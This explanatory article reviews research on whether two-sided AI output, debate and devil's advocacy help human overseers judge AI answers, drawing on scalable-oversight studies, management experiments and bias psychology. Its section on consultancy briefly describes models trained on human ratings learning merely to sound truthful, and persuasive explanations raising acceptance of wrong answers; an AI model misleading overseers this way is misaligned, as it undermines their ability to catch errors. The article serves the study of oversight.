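# Does making an AI argue both sides help people judge its answers more accurately?

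## What arguing both sides means, and how an overseer's accuracy is measured

An AI system argues both sides when it gives the person checking an answer a case for that answer and a case against it. Most chatbots instead give one answer and a fluent text supporting it. Researchers study *two-sided output* as an aid for the *overseer* (or judge), the person who must decide whether an AI's answer is right, often without being able to work it out herself. The idea draws on two lines of work. By the early 1980s, management researchers were comparing ways to criticize a business plan before a company adopts it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems debate before a human judge as one approach to *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

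### One answer in eight formats

A reviewer with good high-school mathematics must accept or reject an AI's answer to a hard entrance-exam problem. The problem asks for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2 and offers four options. The AI has picked option A, π²/4 − 2, which is correct, but the reviewer has no way of knowing that. She can follow a calculation like this but could not produce it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) put people in this position, using this same problem, in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*.

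In the *answer-only* format, she sees the question, the options and the AI's answer, A. A *one-sided explanation* adds a text that argues only for that answer. Here the explanation uses the standard trick of replacing x with −x and adding the two versions of the integral, which eliminates 1 + eˣ. This leaves the integral of x² cos x from 0 to π/2, which equals π²/4 − 2 by integration by parts.

In the simplest two-sided output, *one model's case for and against*, the same model writes up to 250 words on why A might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect. For the integral, the case against lists possible mistakes, such as getting a sign wrong in the last step, which gives π²/4 + 2 (option B), or misapplying the symmetry rule. The solution contains neither mistake, but the reviewer still has to work that out, because the objections only describe how calculations of this kind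 go wrong.

In *devil's advocacy*, which comes from management, a critic attacks a proposal without having to offer an alternative. For example, a critic of answer A might object only that the solution assumes x² cos x is symmetric about zero without proving it. The critic doesn't have to believe the objection either, since Macmillan's textbook definition includes counterarguments that people raise only to test an idea.

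*Dialectical inquiry* sets a proposal against a full counter-proposal built on opposite assumptions, and the two sides then debate. The management scholar Richard Cosier considers the requirement to specify an alternative course of action the fundamental difference from devil's advocacy. The format suits a business plan (expand because demand will grow, or shrink because it will fall) better than an integral, where the counter-proposal would have to be a complete derivation of some other option. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (Schwenk, 1984) compared both methods with the traditional "expert" approach, a one-sided explanation in which staff give the decision-maker an analysis and a proposal.

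A designer can also withhold the letter A and give the reviewer *evidence with no recommendation*. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested a version in which people explored evidence and its uncertainty without a verdict from the AI. For the integral, the evidence might be that the curve stays below 0.6 over an interval a little more than 3 long, so the area must be under 2, and that the four options are about 0.47, 4.47, 5.06 and 14.68. The reviewer then chooses an answer instead of accepting or rejecting one.

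In a *debate*, two AI debaters argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran turn-based debates with both human and AI debaters. The judge first wrote down how likely each answer seemed. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge and debaters then took turns until the judge ended the debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a shorter form with three turns per debater and at most 100 words a turn. Unlike a written list of pros and cons, a debate lets each side answer the other's last point.

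Studies usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question it. In most studies the assigned answer is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, where raters cannot tell true from false and a model can learn merely to sound truthful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to everyday use, since a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer also hears from a single advocate. However, deployed chatbots are not instructed to defend the wrong answer half the time.

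### What one-sided explanations do to acceptance

A model can write a one-sided explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and both influence readers. The best evidence comes from Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight obscure yes-or-no or either-or questions, each with a reply from a fictitious AI system that was right half the time. Adding an explanation to the bare answer raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. (People agreed with wrong answers more often even without an explanation because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.) Explanations also raised people's confidence. When the answer was wrong, the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3% to 27.6%, which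 may be the most worrying result for an overseer.

Palod and colleagues found effects in the same direction with exam problems. Compared with the answer alone, a one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0% and of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%. They call such explanations "persuasive but not informative", which is a little stronger than their numbers support. With 25 people per condition and four wrong answers each, the rise on wrong answers amounts to about four judgments in a hundred, and chance could easily produce it. Acceptance of right answers rose more, so overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 58.3%. In both experiments, then, the explanation carried some information but did not help people catch errors, which is an overseer's job.

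Sometimes an explanation helps readers notice that an answer is wrong. In Kim and colleagues' materials, one answer was that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but the explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million out of 430 million. Readers agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides an outright counterexample. Of four kinds of support for people answering law-school logic questions, AI explanations produced the best results. People agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones, which was the highest rate but still less than half. This is likely because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument.

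### Suspicion and discrimination

*Accuracy* is the share of an overseer's verdicts that accept a right answer or reject a wrong one. *Over-reliance* is accepting a wrong answer from an AI, and *under-reliance* is rejecting a right one. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these behaviors from trust, which is an attitude. A person with little trust in a system may still accept its output to save time. *Discrimination* is how well an overseer tells right answers from wrong ones, apart from any general tendency to accept or reject.

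An invented example shows why discrimination needs its own measure. An AI gives 100 right and 100 wrong answers. With no aid, the reviewer accepts 60 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones. With format X, she accepts 40 of each. With format Y, she accepts 70 of the right answers and 50 of the wrong ones.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) |
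|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 50% | 0 | −0.25 |
| Format X | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 50% | 0 | +0.25 |
| Format Y | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 60% | 0.52 | −0.26 |

Over-reliance alone doesn't show whether X or Y makes her judgments more accurate. X cuts the number of wrong answers she accepts from 60 to 40, while Y cuts it only to 50. But X just makes her more suspicious, without helping her tell which answers are wrong. She rejects 20 more wrong answers and 20 more right ones, so her accuracy stays at 50%, which is no better than chance. With Y, she accepts fewer wrong answers and more right ones, and her accuracy rises to 60%.

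The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a method from psychology for separating the ability to notice something from the readiness to report it. Let H be the share of right answers she accepts and F the share of wrong answers she accepts. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) about 0.25 and z(0.7) about 0.52. A d′ of zero means no discrimination. A negative c means a lenient threshold, a positive c a strict one. Format X moves the threshold and leaves d′ at zero, while Y leaves the threshold almost where it was and moves d′. One practical snag is that z is infinite at 0% and 100%, rates that turn up often when each person judges only a few answers. The usual fix adds half a case to each count.

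Suspicion can be useful. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats over-reliance as a threshold for accepting answers that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times the harm of rejecting a right one, X is an improvement on no aid. But the reviewer could have had the same improvement without X by deciding to reject more often. A two-sided text that takes her several minutes to read should make her at least somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

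Formats similar to Format X have been tested on people. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer logic and estimation questions, then showed them AI advice and let them answer again. Some of the advice came with a disclaimer, some had its uncertain words highlighted, and some left the final answer implicit. They counted only the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice, since someone who already agreed with the advice had not relied on it. The interventions reduced over-reliance, but mostly by reducing all reliance, including useful reliance. Only the plain disclaimer both reduced over-reliance and increased useful reliance, and only on the logic questions.

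People's threshold can also shift without changing their accuracy. Benk and Miller asked 290 people whether a given theme ran through sets of 16 words, some with AI help and some without. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the conditions. But people who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence before they said a theme was present, and those who knew more about the task shifted as much as the rest.

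An overseer's threshold can also be too strict. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets, from skin-cancer diagnosis to fake-news detection, with more than 41,000 human decisions. When people's own first judgment conflicted with the AI's, they adopted right advice only 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. They were more stubborn than credulous, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer. Like the credulous readers of one-sided explanations, they were poor at telling right advice from wrong.

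*Calibration* concerns stated confidence. An overseer is well calibrated if, among all the answers to which she gives a 70% chance of being right, about 70% are right. The usual score is the *Brier score*, the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the probability she states in case i and oᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time earns 0.25. (Some researchers add up the gaps for both possible answers, which doubles every score, so figures from different studies may not be comparable.) Suppose that the reviewer with format Y, whose verdicts are right 60% of the time, states 60% confidence in each. Her score is 0.24. If the same verdicts come with 90% confidence, it is 0.33, worse than admitting ignorance. An aid can therefore improve her verdicts and still leave her with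 a false idea of how good they are.

### Compared with what?

How good a format looks can depend on what researchers compare it with. Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat when the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time, because a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) does not force the consultant to defend wrong answers, and it compares debate with both consultancy and the answer alone.

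Showing people more than the bare answer doesn't always make their judgments more accurate. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 undergraduates check AI answers to competition mathematics. They judged 83.6% correctly from the answer alone and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. The difference is tiny, but it shows that people who can check a problem themselves may gain nothing from an argument about it. A score taken before the aid can also serve as a baseline. Carro and colleagues recorded what each judge believed beforehand, and their judges scored 41.3% before a debate and 57.6% after it. Without the starting score, 57.6% would look unimpressive.

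Sources can also help people judge answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding three web links under the bare answer raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and cut agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. This is the pattern of format Y, and it appeared even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Debate studies often exclude this comparison by design. The judges in Rahman and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) could not see the scientific articles behind the claims, so the study could not test whether debate works better than reading them. Michael and colleagues' judges, who were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, could not read the story they were asked about either. The researchers had chosen questions that every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. Reading does take longer,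 since the stories averaged about 27,700 characters and the sessions about 1,000 words. Debate makes the most sense when the overseer cannot read or understand the source.

Finally, an overseer's accuracy can be compared with the score she would get by deferring to the AI on every answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison explicitly. Its 192 participants questioned a chatbot about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and ended up right 71% of the time. The AI's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by deferring. But as Zhu and colleagues point out, someone who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 90% of the time scores 90% without catching a single error. They therefore give equal weight to accuracy on the AI's right answers and accuracy on its wrong ones, which lowers the score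 for deferring every time to 50%.

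## Dialectical inquiry against devil's advocacy: the management experiments

A board that receives a plan from its staff is in much the same position as an overseer reading a one-sided explanation, because the staff know more than the board does and their report argues for a single course. Mason (1969), in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, saw the main danger in the assumptions behind such a plan. Mason argued that a good planning method should expose those assumptions so that managers can reconsider them, and should also suggest better ones, which existing methods often failed to do.

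Mason took the remedy from C. West Churchman's account of Hegel's philosophy, in which the conflict between a thesis and its antithesis leads to a synthesis that goes beyond both. He tried it at a company whose top executives had split into two camps. According to Simko (1992), in *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies*, the camps held almost wholly opposed views of how to run the company, and a deadline left no time to test which was right. Mason presented both sides to the executives, going through ordinary figures such as profit and return on investment and showing that every figure fitted either plan. The executives had thought they were arguing about the numbers, but they actually disagreed about the assumptions they used to interpret them. After watching this debate, they wrote a new plan.

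This is weak evidence because Mason studied only one company and had nothing to compare it with. The executives might have done as well after an ordinary meeting. Mason and Ian Mitroff later worked with managers in other organizations, but Simko notes that these field studies did not compare dialectical inquiry with any other method either.

In 1978 Richard Cosier and colleagues ran controlled experiments comparing dialectical inquiry with a plain expert report and with devil's advocacy. Cosier concluded that conflict seemed to be valuable but that a counter-plan might not be the best way to supply it. Whether he was right matters because a counter-plan takes a lot of work for one person to write and another to read.

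### One plan, three procedures

In an invented example, the staff of a garden furniture firm want to build a second factory for $12 million, and the board must decide whether to approve it. The file contains three facts, which each side interprets differently.

| Fact in the file | Plan: build the factory | Counter-plan: add a night shift instead | Devil's advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales rose 9% last year | Demand is growing | The firm won a dead rival's customers, which happens once | One good year is not a trend |
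| A rival closed in spring | The survivors will share its market | The whole market is shrinking | The report doesn't explain why the rival closed |
| Overtime is 15% of wages | The present factory is full | The present factory is badly scheduled | Nobody has checked how many hours the machines run |

With the traditional expert approach, the board sees the facts and the staff's reading of them, and then decides.

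Dialectical inquiry takes longer. The staff first write down the assumptions their plan depends on: demand will keep growing, the market is healthy, and the factory is full. Someone then reverses each assumption and uses the same facts to work out the best plan for a firm in that position, which here is to run a night shift and not build a new factory. An advocate for each plan presents it to the board, taking the facts one at a time. Finally, the board decides which assumptions it believes and bases a plan on those. That plan may differ from both proposals. For instance, the board could run a night shift for a year and build the factory only if sales hold up.

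*Assumptional Analysis* (1979) turned this outline into a more systematic procedure for uncovering and challenging assumptions. Simko reports that in a related version by Emshoff and Mitroff, managers also rate each assumption for importance and certainty. They can then focus the debate on assumptions that are very important but uncertain.

Devil's advocacy starts from the same plan. The staff present it, a critic raises the objections in the last column, and the managers then write a final version. The critic never mentions a night shift, so if the board wants an alternative, it has to think of one itself.

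Researchers have set up these procedures in very different ways, and those differences later became the main subject of dispute. In the simplest version, one person reads a plan and a counter-plan, or a plan and a critique, and then decides alone. In others, half of a group writes a plan with its assumptions, and the other half writes a counter-plan that negates those assumptions. In Chanin and Shapiro's *Comparison of Problem-Solving Technologies* (1982), three "vice presidents" of a simulated firm each wrote a plan from the same data but on conflicting assumptions. Each had three to four minutes to present, and the group had another three to four minutes to discuss the pros and cons of each plan. The group then had six minutes to agree on a set of assumptions and a decision, and up to 45 minutes to work out the final plan.

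### Tasks with a right answer

The experiments most relevant to an overseer's job use tasks with a known right answer, or at least a score that does not depend on anyone's opinion.

Cosier's group mostly used prediction tasks. Schwenk and Cosier (1980), in *Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods*, had 96 business undergraduates predict a company's price/earnings ratio, the price of a share divided by the earnings per share. The students had three figures to go on, which measured the company's liquidity, how fast it sold its inventory, and its debt. In the usual form of such a task, the experimenter generates the true value with a rule like

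Y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + e,

where the x's are the three figures, the b's are weights that the participants do not know, and e is random error. The experimenter also sets R², the share of the variation in Y that the three figures explain. If R² is 0.64, even someone who knows the weights exactly will make predictions that correlate only 0.8 with the truth. Such a task has a right answer, but nobody can hit it every time.

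Some students received an expert's plan for making the predictions, some the plan and a counter-plan, and some the plan and a critique. Schwenk and Cosier thought a critique had an advantage over a counter-plan because it encourages people to examine the expert's assumptions and form their own from the data, instead of pushing them to choose between two contradictory plans. If the expert bases everything on debt, the counter-plan bases everything on liquidity, and the true rule weights all three figures equally, a student who picks either plan will be wrong, but one who hears only that the expert relies too heavily on debt may go back to the figures. AI output that argues for two wrong answers could mislead people in the same way. A counter-plan close to the truth would help a great deal, though, so results from tasks like this must depend partly on how good a counter-plan the researchers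 wrote.

Chanin and Shapiro, critics of this research, summarized the laboratory results of Cosier and his associates as showing that dialectical inquiry did no better than devil's advocacy or the expert report, and sometimes worse. Two 1978 studies that Simko describes fit that summary. In one, 84 MBA students made predictions using advice that either conflicted or mostly agreed. They considered the conflicting advice more helpful, but it did not make their predictions more accurate. This suggests that asking users whether they like a two-sided format may not show whether it improves their accuracy.

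In the other, 108 undergraduates each ran a simulated shop that sold two products. Over eight rounds they set prices, product mix, advertising and sales promotion. After the second round, some began to receive advice in one of the three forms, while a control group received none. The researchers built three markets with different hidden rules and scored everyone on profit. Students with a devil's advocate earned more than those with a counter-plan or a plain expert report in all three markets, but more than the control group in only two.

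An experiment Schwenk published in 1982 may be the most informative of the series because it tested parts of the methods separately and together. Using the same kind of prediction task, Schwenk added a condition in which students received the plan, a critique and a counter-plan together. According to Simko, this combination and plain devil's advocacy both beat the counter-plan alone and the expert report alone. So the counter-plan did no harm, but its readers needed to be told what was wrong with the original plan. An argument for a night shift does not by itself explain why the case for the factory fails, and a reader who cannot work that out is left with two plausible proposals. Chanin and Shapiro objected that Schwenk had "reinvented the wheel", since criticism of both plans was always part of real dialectical inquiry. They were probably right about the history, but the result still matters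 to a designer considering showing two rival answers side by side.

However, the advantage of devil's advocacy was not consistent across experiments. In a 1980 experiment with three decision contexts and three levels of goal difficulty, Cosier found no overall difference between the two methods. People's performance with dialectical inquiry seemed to depend on the context, and the order of the contexts also mattered. Schweiger and Finger (1984) repeated the prediction task and found signs that the order of presentation affected the results. They concluded that the inconsistent findings and order effects raised serious questions about how earlier researchers had set up both methods. For example, if everyone reads the plan before the counter-plan, a researcher cannot tell whether the counter-plan is weak or came too late to change minds. Randomizing the order solves this problem, and it is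 just as necessary when an AI writes the texts.

Dialectical inquiry did better when people had to argue aloud. Chanin and Shapiro had 200 business students in 51 teams play a management game for 12 simulated quarters. Teams that used dialectical inquiry made about $1 million in profit, those that used devil's advocacy made $808,000, and those with no set procedure made $438,000. The dialectical teams also sold more than the devil's advocacy teams (635,000 units against 599,000) and produced more cheaply ($27.64 a unit against $28.80). On written tests about the game, students who had used either method scored higher than the control group, and the two methods did not differ. Across all their measures, Chanin and Shapiro found no consistently significant difference between the two methods. They assigned each method to two whole class sections, so part of any gap may come from differences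 between classes. Profit in such a game also depends on what the competing teams do, so it is a less precise measure than prediction error.

A newer experiment tested devil's advocacy on a *hidden profile*, a problem in which the facts that everyone in a group shares favor one option, but the facts that individual members hold privately show that another is better. For instance, three people on a hiring committee may all have read the same flattering reference for candidate A, while each has separately learned one thing in favor of candidate B. The group will choose well only if its members mention what they know. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups using devil's advocacy made better decisions on such a problem than groups in free discussion. They also found more personal conflict in the devil's advocacy groups, and warned that this might make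 the chosen solution harder to carry out. Similar experiments suggest that the gain may be smaller when the shared facts point more firmly to the wrong option, which is when groups most need help.

### Tasks in which judges graded a plan

Most of the other experiments used a business case with no right answer, and judges graded what people wrote. These grades can show whether a plan looks well reasoned to an expert, but not whether it would have worked, and they have even less to do with whether someone can spot a wrong answer.

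Cosier and Aplin's 1980 study illustrates the difficulty. They mailed a case and a committee's report to planners at the charity United Way of America, who sent back plans of their own. The judges gave the most consistently low ratings to plans from people who had received dialectical inquiry materials, and complained of "an excessive lack of risk-taking". But people who have just read two conflicting accounts of the future may have good reason to be cautious, and there was no outcome to show whether the situation called for more risk.

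Schwenk tested the two methods in *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*. Participants read about a company and proposed strategies for it. Some received an expert's report, a devil's advocate's critique or a dialectical inquiry, either on paper or on videotape, and a control group received no help. People given the written critique came up with more strategic alternatives than those given the written dialectical inquiry or the written expert report. However, the written critique, the videotaped dialectical inquiry and the videotaped expert report all led people to think of fewer narrow alternatives, those within functional areas of the business, than the control group did, so an aid that draws attention to one question can evidently draw it away from others.

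Schwenk also found that devil's advocacy reduced the expert report's influence on people's final recommendations, while dialectical inquiry did not. This finding is closer to an overseer's problem, because arguing both sides is meant to reduce over-reliance. However, the case had no right answer, so the study cannot show whether the people who moved away from the expert were correcting a mistake or discarding good advice. Format X, the invented aid that merely made a reviewer more suspicious, would also have reduced the report's influence. People were more satisfied with both methods than with the expert report alone, but, as with the MBA students, satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy.

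David Schweiger and William Sandberg ran a series of group experiments that compared both methods with *consensus* instead of an expert report. In consensus, a group talks until it agrees, and nobody is assigned to oppose. In the first experiment, which they ran with James Ragan in 1986, groups of MBA students analyzed a business case, and judges who taught or researched management rated their recommendations and the assumptions behind them. According to Simko's summary, groups using either method produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy, as one might expect, since it requires people to write a rival set. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together, and more accepting of their group's decision.

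Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers and followed them as they gained practice. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy again led to better decisions than consensus did. Managers who used them reported rethinking their own assumptions more, but they accepted their group's decisions less. The two methods did not differ, although dialectical inquiry had shown a small advantage among the students. With experience, decisions improved under all three approaches and took less time. People new to a two-sided format may therefore benefit less from it and take longer than people who use it every day, a difference that a one-session experiment will miss.

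*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared the groups' work with that of their individual members. Groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy did significantly better than the average of their own members. Simko adds that they also outdid their best member, while consensus groups showed no significant gain on either comparison. This suggests that assigned conflict helps a group use what its members already know, which agrees with the hidden-profile result. A person reading alone cannot get this benefit.

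Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, tested whether the methods still work when people communicate by computer. They gave groups a case problem with an expert report, a devil's advocate or a dialectical inquiry. Some groups met face to face and others worked by computer. Groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternative solutions and chose a better recommendation than groups with an expert report or a dialectical inquiry. Computer groups considered more alternatives than face-to-face groups but needed more rounds of voting to agree, and they liked the process better but were no more satisfied with the decision.

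Not every study has found that conflict makes people unhappy. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the 1986 design with a computerized business game instead of the written case. Both students and managers were more satisfied with dialectical inquiry than with consensus, and apparently found the debate exhilarating. Chanin and Simko also credited dialectical inquiry with better long-term planning because groups that used it spent more on plant and on research and development, but higher spending doesn't necessarily mean better planning. The study was also very small, with four groups of students and two of managers for each method.

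### Two schools and one disagreement

By the early 1980s, Mason and Mitroff were arguing with Cosier and Schwenk in the management journals about whether anyone had tested dialectical inquiry at all. Mitroff saw it as a way for people with a real stake in a problem to learn and invent new options through heated debate, not as a way to choose the best item from a given list. In his view, students who read two documents in a laboratory were not doing it. Cosier replied that the harder sciences rely on controlled experiments, and asked where medicine would be if researchers threw out every study without real subjects in real settings.

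Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed the 52 studies that had appeared since Mason's. The case and field studies support dialectical inquiry, while the experiments favor devil's advocacy. This split suggests why the two sides never agreed, and that both had a point. Fjermestad also found that results vary with whether people take an active part in the conflict or only receive its products. Most of the field studies lack a comparison group, though, so they show that managers and researchers found dialectical inquiry useful, but not that a critic would have been less useful.

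Schwenk (1989), in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, tried to settle the matter by pooling results. A meta-analysis puts every study on a common scale, usually the standardized difference

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s,

where M₁ and M₂ are the average scores under the two methods and s is the standard deviation of the scores. It then averages these differences, giving larger studies more weight. This can change the verdict on a field full of small experiments. With four groups per method, as in Chanin and Simko's student experiment, a simple comparison of two methods reaches statistical significance only if they differ by about 1.7 standard deviations, which is a huge effect. Someone who reviews such a field by counting significant results will therefore miss most real differences, and will make too much of the few that happen to pass. Schwenk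 did reach different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies. As Simko reports them, neither method is better than the other at introducing conflict into strategic decisions.

The comparison with the plain expert report gave clearer results. Valacich and Schwenk wrote in 1995 that past research had shown that groups performed better with either method than with expert-based approaches. For devil's advocacy, this agrees with nearly all the evidence above. For dialectical inquiry, it is more favorable than the prediction studies, in which people working alone who read a counter-plan did little or no better than those who read only the expert report. This is probably because Valacich and Schwenk were describing groups, whose members can supply the criticism missing from a counter-plan.

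### What carries over to a person reading AI output

Simko objected that the simulated-shop experiment included no structured debate, that Cosier and Aplin's planners each worked alone, and that a business case occupies a group for a few hours at most. These are serious objections to research on corporate planning. But a person checking an AI's answer on a screen works under almost exactly these conditions. An overseer would get from a chatbot the same limited version of dialectical inquiry that Mason and Mitroff refused to recognize, so the experiments they dismissed are the ones that apply to her. AI debate, in which each side can answer the other, is closer to what Mason did.

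In those experiments, a written critique usually did at least as well as a written counter-plan, and a counter-plan seemed to need an accompanying critique to be useful. For the integral in the eight-format example, this would mean that a second derivation ending in option B is of little use unless the text also identifies the line where the first derivation supposedly goes wrong. The evidence is old and comes mostly from students making financial predictions, so it is reasonable only as a starting point for a design.

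The gains that came from groups are harder to transfer to a lone reader, who has no colleagues whose private knowledge an objection might bring out. But she may know something relevant that the AI does not, such as that the rival closed because its owner retired, and an objection that reminds her of it would help in the same way. The social costs should mostly disappear. People in the conflict groups were less willing to accept the group's decision, perhaps because some of them had just lost an argument to a coworker, and someone reading an AI's arguments alone doesn't face that embarrassment.

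Some evidence suggests that the benefit does not depend on heated argument. In Simko's experiments, some groups used a variant of dialectical inquiry in which each half of the group argued for the other half's plan. They performed about as well as groups using ordinary dialectical inquiry, and both did better than consensus groups, but the groups that swapped plans felt significantly less conflict. This is encouraging for written output, which can present opposing arguments without people having to quarrel.

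AI-written objections raise a problem that the management researchers hardly had to consider. A human critic has limited time and some reputation to protect, and *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people assigned to play devil's advocate in a team can struggle to argue points they don't believe. A good objection from such a person is therefore some evidence that the plan has a weakness. A language model will write objections to any plan on request, even a perfect one, so the reader learns nothing from merely getting an objection and has to judge its content.

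## How an objection acts on the person who reads it

An objection can help an overseer only if it changes how she thinks about the answer. Ideally it makes her consider reasons she would not have looked for, and she gives them the weight they deserve. Both steps can fail. Psychologists have studied them since the late 1970s, mostly with people judging social issues or other people.

### Reasons the reader would not have looked for

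People tend to overlook possibilities that conflict with what they already believe. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, credit Francis Bacon with noticing this first, and propose that this tendency causes several biases in how people judge each other and the news. They predicted that people would show less bias if something made them consider the opposite.

In one of the researchers' two experiments, participants read new evidence on a social issue. In the other, participants tested their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers told some participants to consider the opposite, and gave others materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice. For comparison, they told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair did.

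Participants often try to give researchers the result they seem to want, and an instruction to be unbiased makes that result obvious. If participants had only been trying to please, that instruction should have worked best. It probably did less than the instruction to consider the opposite because most people think they are already being fair, so it gives them nothing new to do. Considering the opposite gives them a specific task. For example, a supporter of the death penalty who has just praised a study can ask whether she would have thought as well of it if it had found the opposite result.

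The same exercise weakens *anchoring*, people's tendency to shift their estimates toward a number they have just seen. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, found that an anchor influenced experts less when they listed arguments against it. They argue that an anchor brings to mind knowledge that fits it, and that listing arguments against it brings to mind knowledge that doesn't. An AI's answer probably affects an overseer in much the same way.

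These experiments measured bias, though, and reducing bias doesn't always improve accuracy. It makes sense to move away from an arbitrary number, but an AI's answer is often right. If an AI correctly values a used car at $9,000, a reviewer who lists reasons why that is too much may end up with a less accurate estimate. Considering the opposite helps reviewers tell right answers from wrong ones only if reasons against a wrong answer are easier to find than reasons against a right one, or hold up better when the reviewer checks them.

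Someone who tries hard to find fault with an answer and can't has a little evidence that the answer is right. She loses that evidence when an AI writes the objections for her, because the AI can always find something to object to.

### Accepting half of the text

A reader can also read both cases and believe only the one she likes. *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) uses the term *biased assimilation* for the tendency of people with strong opinions to accept confirming evidence at face value and examine contrary evidence critically.

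Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the experiment and repeat it in an appendix to *Does Counter-attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*. The original researchers surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked 48 with strong, consistent views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. For each study, the student first saw a card with only the result, and then read the method, critics' objections and the replies to them. Students rated how convincing each study was and how far their own views had changed, on scales from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock gave the same materials and questions to 118 people online.

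| | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How much more convincing they found the study showing deterrence, 1979 | +3.2 | −2.2 |
| The same, in the replication | +4.1 | −2.2 |
| Reported change in attitude after both studies, 1979 | +1.5 | −1.7 |
| The same, in the replication | +2.6 | −3.1 |

People on each side found the study that supported their position more convincing. They also said that reading one study for and one against had moved them further toward that position, which the original researchers called *attitude polarization*. If overseers reacted to AI output the same way, seeing both sides would make them more confident in what they already thought.

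Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, but use the time to refute them and then judge them weaker. A long reading time is therefore poor evidence that an objection is working.

The polarization result is much less secure than the ratings. People who are asked how much a study changed their minds may just be reporting which side they are on. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after, instead of asking people about the change, has found polarization. The original experiment also had no control group, since every student read both studies. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different mixtures of evidence, both supporters and opponents moved toward the side they had read more evidence for. Across three large survey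 experiments, Guess and Coppock found no case in which contrary information backfired.

An invented example shows how both findings can be true. A reader thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right, which is odds of 3 to 1. The case for the answer doubles those odds, and the case against it should halve them. If she gives both cases full weight, she ends up back at 75%. If she is biased and lets the case against cut the odds by only a quarter, she ends up at 4.5 to 1, or 82%, so reading both sides has made her more confident. But if she had read only the case for the answer, she would be at 6 to 1, or 86%, so the objection lowered her confidence even though she discounted it. The 1979 experiment could not have detected this effect, because nobody in it read only one side.

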